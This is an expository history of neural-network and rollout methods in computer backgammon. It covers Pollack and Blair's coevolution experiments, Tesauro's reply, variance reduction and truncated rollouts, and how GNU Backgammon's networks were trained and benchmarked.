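Pollack and Blair credited much of this success to the way a self-play opponent improves along with the learner. To test the idea, they modified the procedure so that the champion and the challenger each played the same third network with the same dice. The champion changed only if it lost all its games and the challenger won all of its own. Learning was fast at first and then slowed against a weak fixed opponent, while against a strong one it started very slowly and later sped up. The current champion worked better as the opponent than any of the three fixed ones they tried. They explained that learning is fastest when each side has about an even chance of winning, and that self-play automatically keeps the chances close to even.

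Boyan had seen a similar effect with TD learning. His networks made little progress when they trained against his hand-written program and never learned to beat it consistently, while the self-taught network with 20 hidden units won eight games out of ten against it. He attributed this to the fixed opponent's errors. If the opponent repeatedly misses a winning move in some position, the network never learns that the position is a win, so it never learns to reach that position or to stop its opponent from reaching it.

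Self-play does not completely remove this problem, because the program may miss the winning move for both sides.

### Why backgammon might keep a learner improving

Pollack and Blair thought that randomness alone did not explain the result. Monopoly also uses dice, but an early lead in property tends to grow, whereas in backgammon one roll can reverse which player is likely to win.

To measure this, they collected 100 self-play games still in contact at each stage up to move 120. They estimated the winning chances in each position by playing it out with 200 different dice sequences. The chances typically stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent. Most decisions could therefore still affect the result, so the network had something to learn from them. They acknowledged that the range might be narrower for players stronger than their network.

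They also suggested that backgammon prevents two copies of a program from settling into what they called a "mediocre stable state", in which neither exposes the other's weaknesses. In chess or tic-tac-toe, both sides can reach this state by playing for draws or always choosing the same style of game. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice make it difficult for either player to keep the game within a narrow range of positions.

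This part of their explanation remained a hypothesis because they did not run the same procedure on a game without these properties. The experiment shows that a crude method can learn backgammon, but not which features of the game made that possible.

### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair argued that TD learning gave TD-Gammon some advantage but had not been essential to its success. They believed their networks had reached about the same level as Tesauro's 1992 networks, which had no hand-made features. Tesauro had never tested those networks against Pubeval, so they could not compare the scores directly.

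Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, ran the missing test, with 10,000 games for each network:

| Training method | Hidden units | Games won against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| TD learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| TD learning | 40 | 60.2% |
| Mutation and selection | 20 | 40–45% |

The two networks with 20 hidden units had nearly the same design, so most of the gap between them must come from training. Tesauro estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale of the internet backgammon server FIBS, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. His networks were at a slight disadvantage in the test, because they had learned to value gammons and the test counted only wins.

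Tesauro suspected that mutation and selection had found only the linear part of backgammon strategy. Pubeval consists of two linear functions, one for races and one for everything else, so a network that had also learned the exceptions to linear rules should be able to beat it. When he repeated the experiment, his best network won 41 per cent of its games against Pubeval. Its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. With weights that small, the squashing function in the hidden units has almost no effect, so the whole network behaves like a linear function.

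This is good evidence about the network he trained, but losing to Pubeval is weaker evidence, because Pubeval's separate function for races gave it an advantage in a phase that Pollack and Blair's networks played badly. A network could learn some exceptions and still lose. Tesauro called the explanation a working hypothesis and did not know whether longer training would overcome the problem. Not all evolutionary methods fail in this way. *GP-Gammon* (2005) reports that a program produced by genetic programming, which evolves programs instead of adjusting the weights of a fixed network, won 58 per cent of its games in a 1,000-game test against Pubeval.

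The reply refutes the claim that the two methods had reached similar levels, which was the main reason for thinking that TD learning had contributed little. But mutation and selection did produce a passable player from scratch, which Tesauro also found surprising. Both sets of results fit his earlier account of how the network learns. Backgammon makes the simple ideas easy enough for even a crude method to find, but TD learning was much better at finding the exceptions that separate a passable player from a good one.

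### Early self-play in Go and chess

Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski tested the same approach in Go, which has no dice. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, they first trained a network much like Tesauro's on a small 9×9 board. They feared that it would get stuck if it always played its highest-rated move, so they made it choose moves at random, with higher-rated moves more likely, and gradually reduced the randomness. The network needed 659,000 games of self-play to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public Go program. That was more than three times as many games as Tesauro's best network without hand-made features had needed to play backgammon well.

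Schraudolph and his colleagues then designed a network around the structure of Go. It applied the same weights to similar patterns in different parts of the board, and predicted who would own each point at the end instead of only the final score. With this design, self-play needed 3,000 games to narrowly beat Wally. Since both networks learned from randomised self-play, the first one's slow progress had far more to do with how poorly it suited the game than with the lack of dice.

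Training against other programs worked better still. A network that trained against Wally soon overtook the self-taught one, but after about 2,000 games it began to adapt too closely to Wally and played worse against Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. After another 1,000 games against Many Faces, the network could reliably beat that program at a low playing level.

In chess, Baxter and colleagues compared self-play with games against a variety of opponents. Their program, KnightCap, began with only the standard values of the pieces, and its rating rose from 1650 to about 2110 over 308 games on an internet chess server. A second copy started from the same values, played 600 games against itself, and then lost a 100-game match to the first copy by 89 points to 11. Baxter and colleagues attributed this loss to the lack of variety in self-play without dice, which produced many similar games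 that looked little like those between people.

The match showed that KnightCap learned much more from a few hundred games against varied opponents than from a few hundred against itself, but it was not a fair test of what self-play could achieve with more training. TD-Gammon's networks had learned from hundreds of thousands of games, while KnightCap's self-play copy had only a few hundred and no added randomness. The copy that trained on the server also faced opponents who already knew how to play chess, and they got stronger as it improved because players there preferred evenly matched games.

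Baxter and colleagues also attributed TD-Gammon's success to the fact that a backgammon program can compete with humans without searching deeply. In chess, Othello and Go, a small network has much more difficulty judging a position without working through the tactics. Tesauro had also expected simple linear ideas to be less useful in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it. He thought that self-play in such games would need an artificial source of variety, such as random starting positions or some randomness in choosing moves. The later success of self-play in Go, including in *Temporal difference search* (Silver, 2012), shows that dice help a program learn but are not required.

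## Rollouts as a check on the program's own judgment, from 1992

In the early 1990s, neither expert opinion nor TD-Gammon's own estimates could reliably identify the best move in a close decision, so it was hard to establish that a move was an error. Rollouts were a better test. In 1992 the magazine *Inside Backgammon* published TD-Gammon rollouts that contradicted an opening play experts had favoured for thirty years. By 1995, according to Tesauro, rollouts were rapidly becoming the standard way for experts to check a move. But the program that ran the rollout was often the one whose judgement was in doubt, so it is not obvious why anyone should have trusted the result.

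### How a rollout works

In a rollout, one fixed program plays a position to the end many times, moving for both sides. To compare two moves, A and B:

1. Set up the position that results from move A.
2. Roll random dice and let the program play the game out, choosing its usual move for whichever side is on roll.
3. Record the result as 1, 2 or 3 points, positive for a win and negative for a loss.
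4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 thousands of times and average the results.
5. Do the same for move B, and choose the move with the higher average.

The evaluator only chooses the moves. The equity comes from how the games end.

### Sampling error

The average of a short rollout depends heavily on the dice. Kit Woolsey recalled in the online magazine GammOnLine (2000) that when he first got Expert Backgammon, a commercial program of the early 1990s, he rolled out all the opening plays 1,296 times each. For an opening 4-2, bringing two checkers down from the 13-point came out slightly ahead of making the 4-point. A rollout of more than 5,000 games showed that that result was a fluke and that making the point was considerably better.

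If the results of single games have a standard deviation of s, the average of N games has a standard error of s/√N, and the 95 per cent interval is about ±1.96 × s/√N. Halving the interval therefore takes four times as many games.

*Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, a web page that uses eXtreme Gammon to recheck a book of positions, gives a typical modern example. A player hits a blot on his 5-point and must then play a 3. He can bring a checker from his 13-point to his 10-point, or carry the hitting checker on to his 2-point. After 5,184 games for each move, the equities were −0.070 and −0.194, each with an interval of ±0.007. Working backwards, the spread of a single result was

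s = 0.007 × √5,184 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.26 points

This is far too small for raw results, which are always at least one point from zero. In the rollout of the better move, the player won 15.1 per cent of games plain, 26.4 per cent by gammon and 1.1 per cent by backgammon, and lost 27.3, 26.3 and 3.8 per cent in the same ways. Ignoring the cube, these results average −0.20 and their squares average 2.97, so the raw standard deviation is √(2.97 − 0.04) ≈ 1.7 points. An ordinary rollout would need about 230,000 games to reach the same precision, so each of the 5,184 games gave as much precision as about 44 ordinary ones.

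Programs can reduce the number of games a rollout needs partly by controlling the dice. Many programs make sure that each of the 36 possible first rolls comes up equally often, or each of the 1,296 combinations of the first two. Most of the reduction comes from estimating how lucky each player was and subtracting that luck from the result.

A comparison of two moves must allow for the uncertainty in both averages. If each has an interval of ±0.007, the difference has an interval of ±√(0.007² + 0.007²) ≈ ±0.010. The gap of 0.124 in this example is far larger, but many decisions are much closer. In a published exchange of letters, Jake Jacobs and David Montgomery discuss whether to play an opening 2-1 by "slotting", which puts a lone checker on the 5-point in the hope of covering it next turn, or by "splitting" the two back checkers. Jacobs had rolled out each play 864 times with JellyFish,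 a commercial neural-network program. Splitting won 50.1 per cent and slotting 49.5 per cent, and he took the difference in equity to be two standard errors. Montgomery pointed out that it was only about 1.4. In a longer rollout of 12,960 games, slotting won 50.0 per cent and splitting 49.8.

### Subtracting the luck

Fredrik Dahl's JellyFish 2.0 introduced this method, known as variance reduction, in early 1996. Montgomery's *Variance Reduction* (2000) explains it with a position that can last only two more rolls. Blue wins at once if he rolls a double. Otherwise White rolls, and Blue wins only if she fails to bear off her last checker, which happens a quarter of the time. Blue's true winning chance is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5 per cent.

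The luck of a roll is the difference between Blue's chances after it and his average chances before it:

| Roll | Probability | Blue's chances before | Blue's chances after | Blue's luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rolls a double | 1/6 | 37.5% | 100% | +62.5 |
| Blue rolls no double | 5/6 | 37.5% | 25% | −12.5 |
| White fails to bear off | 1/4 | 25% | 100% | +75 |
| White bears off | 3/4 | 25% | 0% | −25 |

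Suppose Blue rolls no double and White then fails to bear off. Blue wins, so the raw result is 100. His total luck is −12.5 + 75 = 62.5, and subtracting it gives an adjusted result of 37.5. If White bears off instead, the raw result is 0 and Blue's total luck is −37.5, so the adjusted result is still 37.5. If Blue rolls a double, he wins with total luck of 62.5, and the adjusted result is 100 − 62.5 = 37.5. When the luck values are exact, a single game gives the right answer whatever the rolls.

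In a real position the program has only its evaluator's estimates, which it averages over all possible rolls at each turn, as a 1-ply search does. If v<sub>t</sub> is the estimate after the actual roll at turn t, and v̄<sub>t</sub> is the average over all the rolls, then

adjusted result = actual result − Σ<sub>t</sub> (v<sub>t</sub> − v̄<sub>t</sub>)

This method does not bias the result, even when the program's estimates are wrong. The program subtracts the difference between an estimate and the average of the set it belongs to, and these differences average zero over many games. Players distrusted the method at first because it used the program's estimates, and they ran rollouts because they did not trust those estimates. Dahl also initially kept the details secret, which added to their distrust.

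Bad estimates only make the method less efficient. Montgomery tried rough luck values of +50, −10, +45 and −15 in the two-roll position, and each adjusted game was still worth about eight ordinary ones. He then reversed the signs of the correct values, so that every lucky roll counted as unlucky. The average still tended to 37.5 per cent, but it took four adjusted games to equal one ordinary game. In one very unusual position, JellyFish 2.0's adjusted results also varied slightly more than its raw ones.

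Montgomery estimated that one adjusted game was usually worth about 25 ordinary games. Zare (2002), a mathematician who wrote about backgammon, gave a more cautious estimate in the guide *Rollouts*: ten or more in positions that the program judges well, and perhaps only three in others. One of Zare's examples shows a much larger gain. Zare rolled out the same position twice with Snowie, another commercial program. Without variance reduction, 21,600 games gave an interval of ±0.013. With variance reduction, 1,440 games gave ±0.008, so each adjusted game was worth about 40 ordinary ones. The adjusted rollout also used a 1-ply search instead of 0-ply play. Because it needed far fewer games, players had time to let the program search deeper for every move.

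The same subtraction can be used to analyse games between real opponents. A game's result is its starting equity plus luck plus the difference between the players' errors, so Zare (2000) subtracted the estimated luck to estimate that difference. He preferred this to adding up the errors that Snowie finds, because Snowie counts its own choices as correct. He tried it on a game that JellyFish won against Snowie, scored as +1. The estimated luck was +0.865, which left 0.135 for better play. One game is little evidence, but the method could greatly shorten a match between a program and someone trying to exploit it. If each adjusted game gave as much information as 25 unadjusted ones, detecting an edge of 0.05 points would take about 400 games instead of 10,000. The reduction would probably be smaller if the opponent steered the program into positions that it evaluates badly, since the luck estimates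 would be worse there.

### Stopping before the end

A truncated rollout stops each game after a few turns and records the evaluator's estimate of the position reached. Each game takes less time and involves fewer dice rolls, so luck affects the result less. Estimates such as +0.3 also vary less from game to game than final results such as +1 or −2. Zare found that truncation could cut the time needed for a rollout by a factor of up to 50.

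Stopping the games early makes the result depend directly on the evaluator's estimates. If it overrates the positions where the games stop, the average will be too high however many games are played. The GNU Backgammon manual describes this as trading sampling error for systematic error, and argues that the trade is often worthwhile. Different games stop in different positions, so some of the evaluator's mistakes cancel. When two moves lead to similar positions, the remaining mistakes tend to affect both averages alike.

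Truncated rollouts are therefore better for choosing between similar moves than for deciding whether to accept a double, because that decision depends on the equity itself. Zare would use one to choose between two ways of splitting the back checkers, but not to decide whether to hit. A rollout can safely stop once the players are bearing off with no contact, if the program has an exact table of winning chances for such positions.

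An ordinary 2-ply search amounts to a rollout that stops after two turns, with 0-ply play in between. It covers every roll instead of a random sample, so it has no sampling error, but its result depends entirely on the evaluator's estimates of positions only two turns away.

### Why a rollout usually beats the evaluator behind it

A single evaluation applies the network to one position, so any mistake directly affects the answer. In a rollout, the dice soon lead to many different positions. The program may misplay some of them, but most of its mistakes require a particular position and roll, so each affects only a small share of the games. The mistakes also don't all favor the same side. If the games continue to the end, the program uses actual wins and losses instead of the network's guesses about who will win.

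Choosing moves by rollout should also improve play for a mathematical reason. For a program P, V<sub>P</sub>(m) is the average result of making move m and then letting P play both sides. A "rollout player" runs a rollout for each legal move and chooses the one with the highest V<sub>P</sub>(m). P's own choice is among those moves, so with enough games in each rollout, the rollout player never chooses a worse move than P by this measure. Adding up the gains over a game, as in the performance difference lemma, shows that the rollout player cannot lose to P in the long run.

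That guarantee covers only games against P. Montgomery stressed that a rollout finds the move that is best if both players then play exactly as the program does, and different moves can be best against different opponents. A rollout player that beats P could still lose more than P does to an opponent who seeks out unusual positions.

### Tesauro and Galperin's experiments

The theory does not predict how large the improvement will be. Tesauro and Galperin measured it in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1997) by having programs roll out their moves during play. Because good moves often differ by only about 0.01 points, Tesauro and Galperin estimated that each candidate move would need 10,000 or more rollout games. They saved time by ending the rollouts of moves that were clearly worse than the leading move or practically equal to it. One decision still required the program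 to choose about a million moves inside the rollouts, so they used IBM supercomputers with 16 to 32 processors.

They tested programs ranging from one that moved at random to TD-Gammon 2.1. Three used linear networks that had learned from expert moves. To measure errors, they used about 800 test positions in which TD-Gammon had already rolled out every legal move. They also had the linear programs play thousands of games against TD-Gammon at 0-ply:

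| Program | Error per move without rollouts (mEq) | With rollouts (mEq) | Points per game against TD-Gammon without rollouts | With rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 330 | 131 | – | – |
| Linear, board only | 40.0 | 12.4 | −0.52 | −0.01 |
| The same, with random noise added | 66.5 | 17.5 | −0.65 | −0.02 |
| Linear, with a few extra features | 29.1 | 7.5 | −0.32 | +0.04 |
| 10 hidden units | 15.2 | 3.2 | – | – |
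| TD-Gammon 2.1, 80 hidden units | 12.0 | 1.8 | – | – |

The networks with hidden units were too slow for full rollouts, so their games stopped after 11 and 7 steps respectively.

Even with rollouts, the random program made errors more than ten times as large as those of TD-Gammon at 0-ply, so using real game results cannot make up for hopeless play in the games being rolled out. The noisy linear network did much better. The noise added 26.5 mEq of error per move in ordinary play but only about 5 with rollouts. Random mistakes of this kind are the easiest for a rollout to average out.

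The game results are the strongest evidence because they do not depend on TD-Gammon's evaluation of any move. In these games, rollouts brought two weak programs roughly level with TD-Gammon at 0-ply, with a standard error of about 0.02 points per game.

The last row is less certain. Tesauro and Galperin warned that TD-Gammon's network had also produced the rollouts used to grade it, so any error in its evaluations could affect both the test and the answers. They estimated that the best humans would score 5 to 6 mEq on the same test and suggested that the truncated rollouts might be superhuman. But a human who found a better move in a position that TD-Gammon misplayed would be marked down for it.

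Gregory Galperin had described an earlier version of the method in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (1994). He wrote it for the proceedings of a research meeting held that January, but it appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in April 2025. He reported that choosing moves by rollout beat the underlying program 75 per cent of the time. He also noted that the method works only if the evaluator is not "coherently flawed" in a way that makes it systematically overlook an important strategy. One might be able to prove that rollouts do no harm if the evaluator's errors were pure noise, but he called that assumption naive.

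### How experts used rollouts

Before computers, players rolled positions out by hand. They needed several hours to play a hundred games and learned very little from them. With Expert Backgammon, they could run 1,296 games in a little over an hour. The program used hand-written rules and played only at intermediate level, but by 1995, according to Tesauro, experts generally trusted such rollouts for choosing moves in normal positions without too much contact. They trusted them less for doubling decisions, where an error in the equity itself matters. Experts accepted TD-Gammon's rollouts almost without exception for both kinds of decision.

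Woolsey tested this trust by rolling out the same positions with Expert Backgammon and with a program he had written himself. Even in simple positions where one side was holding an anchor and waiting for a shot, the two programs' equities sometimes differed by up to 0.1 points. At least one program was badly misplaying one side, and he could not easily tell where. He found rollouts much more reliable for comparing two candidate moves that led to similar positions.

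JellyFish and Snowie brought neural-network rollouts to ordinary tournament players. Most early rollouts used 0-ply play for speed, and Woolsey gave examples of serious blunders by both programs at that setting. He advised players to check how the program handled the first few rolls, since a mistake there would affect far more of the games than a later one. JellyFish also let a person play one or both sides of a rollout while it subtracted the luck. This was slow, but the player could correct the program's moves and learn how to play the position. Zare considered this the best kind of rollout available.

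By 2001 Woolsey was running his recorded matches through Snowie's 2-ply search (labelled 3-ply in Snowie) and rolling out the decisions where he doubted its result. Most rollouts agreed with the search. *When God is Wrong* (Woolsey 2001) presents about twenty positions, from a few weeks of play, in which the two differed sharply.

In one of them, Woolsey had a 4-3 to play early in a match to 11 points. He was going to make his 3-point with the 3, and had to decide how to play the 4. He could leave his anchor on the opponent's 3-point with one of its two checkers, or keep the anchor and move a checker from his 11-point to his 7-point. He was slightly ahead in the race and had the stronger home board, so he left the anchor. Snowie's search counted this as a blunder, but the rollout reversed the verdict:

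| Move | 2-ply search | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the anchor | −0.588 | −0.488 |
| Keep the anchor | −0.499 | −0.599 |

The search favoured keeping the anchor by 0.089, but the rollout favoured leaving it by 0.111. The rollout used only 72 games for each move, but Woolsey estimated that variance reduction made them equivalent to 1,000 to 1,500 ordinary games. His 95 per cent intervals were usually narrower than ±0.05, which gives about ±0.07 for the difference between two moves, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the rollout's result. The true margin may still be smaller than 0.111, because Woolsey chose his most striking examples, and luck is more likely to have exaggerated the difference in those.

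The rollout gave a different result even though it used a shallower, 1-ply search to choose each move. Woolsey could not explain Snowie's large error beyond saying that the program overestimated his winning chances with the anchor.

Woolsey noted that rollouts tend to favour the program's original choice. A program that misevaluates a position will also misplay the turns that follow, which can make the better move look worse than it is. A rollout that contradicts the program's choice is therefore stronger evidence than one that confirms it.

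### Systematic error

The identity for an opponent's winnings also applies when a program plays both sides. In the long run, a full rollout's average for White is

White's true equity + Black's expected errors − White's expected errors

In a rollout, the program's mistakes cancel out if they hurt both sides equally. If it misplays White's side more than Black's, the average result is too low for White, and playing more games will not correct it. A truncated rollout also adds the evaluator's average error in the positions where the games stop.

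The imbalance is largest when only one side has difficult decisions. Zare rolled out a position in which Black had to contain a single White checker, while White had almost no choices. Most mistakes would therefore be Black's, so every rollout should underestimate his equity. Snowie's 2-ply rollouts of 360 games gave Black between 0.525 and 0.542, with intervals of about ±0.015. A JellyFish rollout of 9,000 games gave 0.464 ± 0.004. The JellyFish result had the narrower interval but was almost certainly less accurate, because JellyFish played containment positions badly.

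The same problem can affect the opening. Woolsey suspected in 2000 that rollouts undervalued slotting with a 2-1 because it leads to more backgames, which the programs played poorly. Snowie 4, a later version reputed to play backgames much better, favoured the slot, according to the article *Snowie 4*.

In most positions nobody knows the true equity, so a systematic error can go unnoticed. Zare found an exception in a bear-off simple enough to calculate exactly. The player who owns the cube should redouble, because redoubling has an equity of 0.815 and waiting only 0.775. Snowie's rollout of 2,592 games gave 0.812 ± 0.002 for redoubling and 0.827 ± 0.003 for waiting. The rollout overvalued waiting because Snowie, playing the other side, would wrongly accept a double on the next turn.

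Against Snowie, waiting was the better choice. It gave up 0.040 points in theory but gained about 0.052 from Snowie's later mistake, a small but clear case of steering. Redoubling was better against an opponent who passed correctly at least a third of the time. Zare got the right decision with a different kind of rollout, which stopped at the bear-off table before Snowie could make the mistake. Running the original rollout for longer would only have narrowed the interval around 0.827.

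## GNU Backgammon and eXtreme Gammon, 1999 to 2015

A rollout corrects a program's judgement of one position at a time. The volunteers who developed GNU Backgammon wanted the network to learn from these corrections, so that it would play better in other positions too, without the extra computing. Their program is free software, and its code and mailing list show in detail how it works and how they trained it. eXtreme Gammon, which Xavier Dufaure de Citres released commercially in 2009, proved stronger, but he has not published how he trained it.

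### GNU Backgammon's three networks

The program's evaluation code, *eval.c* (Wong, 2018), first sorts each position into a class, and each class has its own network:

- In a **race**, the two sides have passed each other and can no longer hit or block.
- In a **contact** position, they still can.
- A **crashed** position is a contact position in which at least one side has only about six useful checkers left. The rest have left the board or sit on its 1- and 2-points, where they can do little.

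The contact and crashed networks each take 250 inputs, 125 for each player. One hundred of these give the number of checkers on each point and on the bar, much as in TD-Gammon. The other 25 are hand-made features, and a comment in the code credits Berliner with most of them. Three examples show what they measure:

- **Hitting chances.** The program counts how many of the 36 rolls hit at least one blot and divides by 36. It checks 39 ways for one checker to hit another, nearly the same list that BKG used in 1977.
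- **Containment.** The program looks for the place from which an opposing checker would have the fewest escaping rolls. If that number is n, the input is (36 − n)/36. Directly behind a prime of six no roll escapes, so the input is 1.
- **Backgame.** If a player holds at least two points in the opponent's home board, the input is (c − 3)/4, where c is the number of his checkers there or on the bar. With five checkers back it is 0.5.

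These features do not have to be exact. A comment describes one of them as the chance that a checker on the bar fails to enter, but the formula gives the chance that at least one of the two dice is blocked. With three points closed, the input is therefore 0.75 instead of 0.25. Both numbers depend only on how many points are closed, and the network was trained with this formula, so it can still use the input.

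Each network has five outputs: the chances of winning (w), of winning at least a gammon (g), of winning a backgammon (b), and of losing at least a gammon (g′) or a backgammon (b′). The cubeless equity is

2w − 1 + g + b − g′ − b′

*Testing a new contact/crashed input* (2012), from an independent developer's blog, shows a line of GNU Backgammon's training data with the values 0.620, 0.244, 0.010, 0.088 and 0.002, which give an equity of about +0.40. GNU Backgammon corrects impossible estimates. For example, once a player has borne off a checker, it sets that player's chance of losing a gammon to zero.

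### Endgame databases

In the last stage of a race, the program looks up the answer in a table instead of using a network. Anthon describes two kinds. The one-sided table covers up to 15 checkers on a player's first six points, which allows 54,264 arrangements. For each arrangement, it gives the chances that the player will need one turn, two turns, three turns and so on to finish.

The program combines the entries for the two players. Suppose the player on roll finishes in two turns with probability 0.6 and in three with probability 0.4, while his opponent is equally likely to need two or three. The player on roll wins if he needs no more turns than his opponent, which happens with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This method is slightly inexact because a player who is behind may do better by taking risks, which a one-sided table does not account for.

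The two-sided table stores the answer for each pair of arrangements, so it has no such error. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of checkers. Even with at most six checkers a side, there are 924 × 924 pairs, or about 850,000.

### Move filters and search

GNU Backgammon avoids most of the computation of deeper search by discarding moves early. It evaluates every legal move at 0-ply, then uses a move filter to select which ones to search more deeply. The "large" filter keeps up to 16 moves whose equity is within 0.320 of the best move's. The "world class" setting combines a 2-ply search with a narrower filter, "supremo" uses 2-ply with the large filter, and "grandmaster" searches to 3-ply.

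The program also saves time inside the search by following only the reply that looks best at 0-ply for each roll (Michel, 2016, *The little engine that could... Neural Network*). With 20 legal moves per roll, this cuts a 2-ply search from about 3.5 million evaluations to 20 × 21 × (20 + 21 × 20), or about 185,000. Small "pruning" networks, which originally had five hidden units, speed up the search further by selecting which replies the full network compares.

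These shortcuts make the search dependent on the 0-ply network. If the network rates the best move more than 0.320 below its top-rated move, the large filter removes the best move and the deeper search never considers it. If the network selects the wrong reply for the opponent, the search follows a line that a good opponent would not play. Michel concluded that the 0-ply evaluation "has to be pretty good", and he doubted that a simpler evaluator with a deeper search would do better.

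### Cube decisions

The networks' estimates do not account for the doubling cube, so the program converts them into cube decisions with a formula that Rick Janowski devised. The formula blends the equities from two extreme assumptions about the player who owns the cube. One is that the cube is "dead", meaning he will never get to use it, so his equity is the same as in a game without a cube. The other is that it is "live", meaning he can always redouble at the ideal moment, when his opponent does equally well by taking or passing.

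Take a position without gammons, in which the owner wins with probability p. His equity per unit of the stake is 2p − 1 with a dead cube. With a live one, the ideal moment comes at p = 0.8, where his equity is +1. It is −1 at p = 0, and the straight line between these points is 2.5p − 1. The program then calculates

cubeful equity = (1 − x)(2p − 1) + x(2.5p − 1)

where x measures how efficiently the owner will use the cube. Wong sets x to 0.68 in contact and crashed positions and between 0.60 and 0.70 in races.

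Suppose the opponent doubles when the player has a 22 per cent chance of winning. The dead-cube equity is −0.56 and the live-cube equity is −0.45, so the blend is about −0.485. At the doubled stake, the player loses 0.97 on average by taking, slightly less than the 1 he loses by passing. The two losses are equal when his chance of winning is 0.5/(2 + 0.5x), or 21.4 per cent. This break-even point was 25 per cent when the calculation ignored the value of owning the cube.

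The same 0.68 applies to a quiet backgame and to an exchange of hits, although the right moment to double is much easier to miss when one roll can greatly change the chances of winning. A cube error can therefore come from the formula as well as the network.

### From self-play to selected positions

GNU Backgammon began with self-play, like TD-Gammon, but self-play did not make it as strong. *GNU Backgammon overview/background* (Johansen, 2003) reports that the self-taught program reached only about 1600 on FIBS, an intermediate rating. Its contact and race networks also used inconsistent scales, so the program would not break contact when it was ahead in the race, and sometimes would not keep contact when it was behind. Berliner had found the same problem, the blemish effect, at the borders between his classes of positions. Joseph Heled, who took over the training, tried adding a network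 for backgames and priming battles, but dropped it because it was even less consistent with the others.

Heled then changed the way the network learned. Johansen describes the procedure:

1. The network plays many games against itself.
2. For each position, the program calculates the cubeless equity at 0-ply and at 1-ply. If the two differ by more than about 0.1, it saves the position, because the network probably misunderstands it.
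3. The program rolls out every saved position, using the same network to choose the moves.
4. A network trains on the saved positions, with the rollout results as targets. It goes through the whole collection many times in random order, taking smaller steps as its weights settle.

Each correction changes the weights by α(R − Y) times the gradient of Y, where Y is an output of the network and R is the rollout result. TD-Gammon used the network's own next prediction in place of R, and that prediction depended on the luck of a single roll. The selection in step 2 also concentrates training on positions where the network has the most to learn.

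The new network was much stronger. With a 2-ply search and a better way of evaluating races, the program reached about 1850 to 1900 on FIBS, although the rating does not show how much of the gain came from the training. The independent developer's blog reports a cleaner comparison, in which a network trained on GNU Backgammon's training positions beat the developer's best self-taught network by 0.047 points per game over 100,000 games, with a standard error of 0.004. The winning network was also larger, which may explain part of the margin.

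In late 2001, Heled gave crashed positions their own network. Johansen recalls that the program improved greatly but still played crashed positions badly. He suggested that the contact network had improved because it no longer used part of its capacity on them.

### Teaching 0-ply to imitate 2-ply

Heled later began selecting positions by comparing moves instead of equities. Whenever a 2-ply search chose a different move from 0-ply play, he added the positions after both moves to the training set. Heled (2012) explains that adding them in pairs was meant to improve the network's choice of moves. Training on the pair directly corrects the difference between the two estimates, which decides the move.

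The developers' accounts disagree about the target values. Johansen writes that the program rolled out these positions as well. But Heled wrote, in a message quoted in Albert's *Is it time for Gnubg 0.15?* (2006), that the network had learned from 2-ply evaluations and that rollouts had not made a good training base. Heled's account is more reliable, since he did the work and Johansen admits in several places to guessing. A comment in the crashed training file also describes its values as 2-ply evaluations. On this account, the network learned to produce directly the evaluations that had previously required a search. A 2-ply search with the improved network was then stronger too, and could supply better targets for the next round.

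The method works only if the search or rollout is better than the evaluation it is supposed to correct, as Heled pointed out in an exchange that Roark (2005) quotes. In ordinary positions, even Tesauro's simple Pubeval played well enough for its rollouts to improve on its own estimates, so training could start from it. Heled saw the lack of such a starting point as the biggest problem for unusual positions, and he asked whether anyone could write even a simple strategy that played both sides reasonably. Self-play is also unlikely to supply the strange positions that an opponent might aim for, because positions enter the collection only if they come up.

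### Measuring progress

According to Johansen, two good networks can be so close in strength that it takes millions of games to tell which is better. The project therefore built a benchmark, for which volunteers, mainly Ian Shaw, rolled out hundreds of thousands of positions from online games. Heled never trained on these positions, so a network could not score well by memorising them.

*Testing a new contact/crashed input* gives the sizes of the two collections in 2012:

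| Class | Training positions | Benchmark decisions | GNU Backgammon's 0-ply error (mEq per decision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 605,054 | 107,485 | 10.5 |
| Crashed | 305,146 | 100,000 | 11.0 |
| Race | 251,862 | 111,008 | 1.01 |

Each benchmark decision consists of a position, a roll and the rolled-out equities of the best five moves. The program being tested chooses a move, and its score is the average equity it gives up. The errors are larger than in ordinary play because the volunteers included many positions on which 0-ply and 2-ply disagreed.

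The blog compared nine programs' scores with their results in games. The contact score alone predicted the results almost perfectly, and the crashed score added next to nothing. Developers who want to win more games therefore have little reason to work on crashed positions. That would leave errors that an opponent could exploit by bringing about such positions more often than usual.

### Michel's retraining

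Philippe Michel nevertheless started with the crashed network. Its equities were dubious, and they often changed sharply between odd and even search depths. Michel (2012), in *Alternative weights files and call for benchmarkers (long)*, reports the total benchmark errors after each change to the training data:

| Training data for the crashed network | Checker-play error | Cube error |
|---|---|---|
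| Original network | 771 | 1,088 |
| Average of 3-ply and 4-ply evaluations | 747 | 753 |
| Two further rounds of the same | 741, then 753 | 776, then 787 |
| Rollouts of 1,296 games for every position | 766 | 514 |
| The same, with 700 to 800 new positions | 730s | not given |

Averaging the 3-ply and 4-ply estimates stopped helping because the true value was often higher or lower than both, as Michel found when he rolled out the worst cases. Rolling out the whole training set more than halved the original cube error but barely reduced the errors in checker play.

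The new positions addressed a weakness that players had reported. The program was bad at moving a prime home from the far side of the board to keep one or two checkers trapped. It made bizarre stacks instead of rolling the prime forward point by point. Michel first tried removing unnatural stacks from the training set, with little effect. He then played through such positions himself and checked the program's top-ranked moves at 0-ply. If they looked wrong, he added the positions they led to, along with the position after his own move. These additions made up about a quarter of one per cent of the crashed training set but cut its checker-play error by about 4 per cent. The automatic selection had not supplied enough of these positions, so a person had to notice the problem first.

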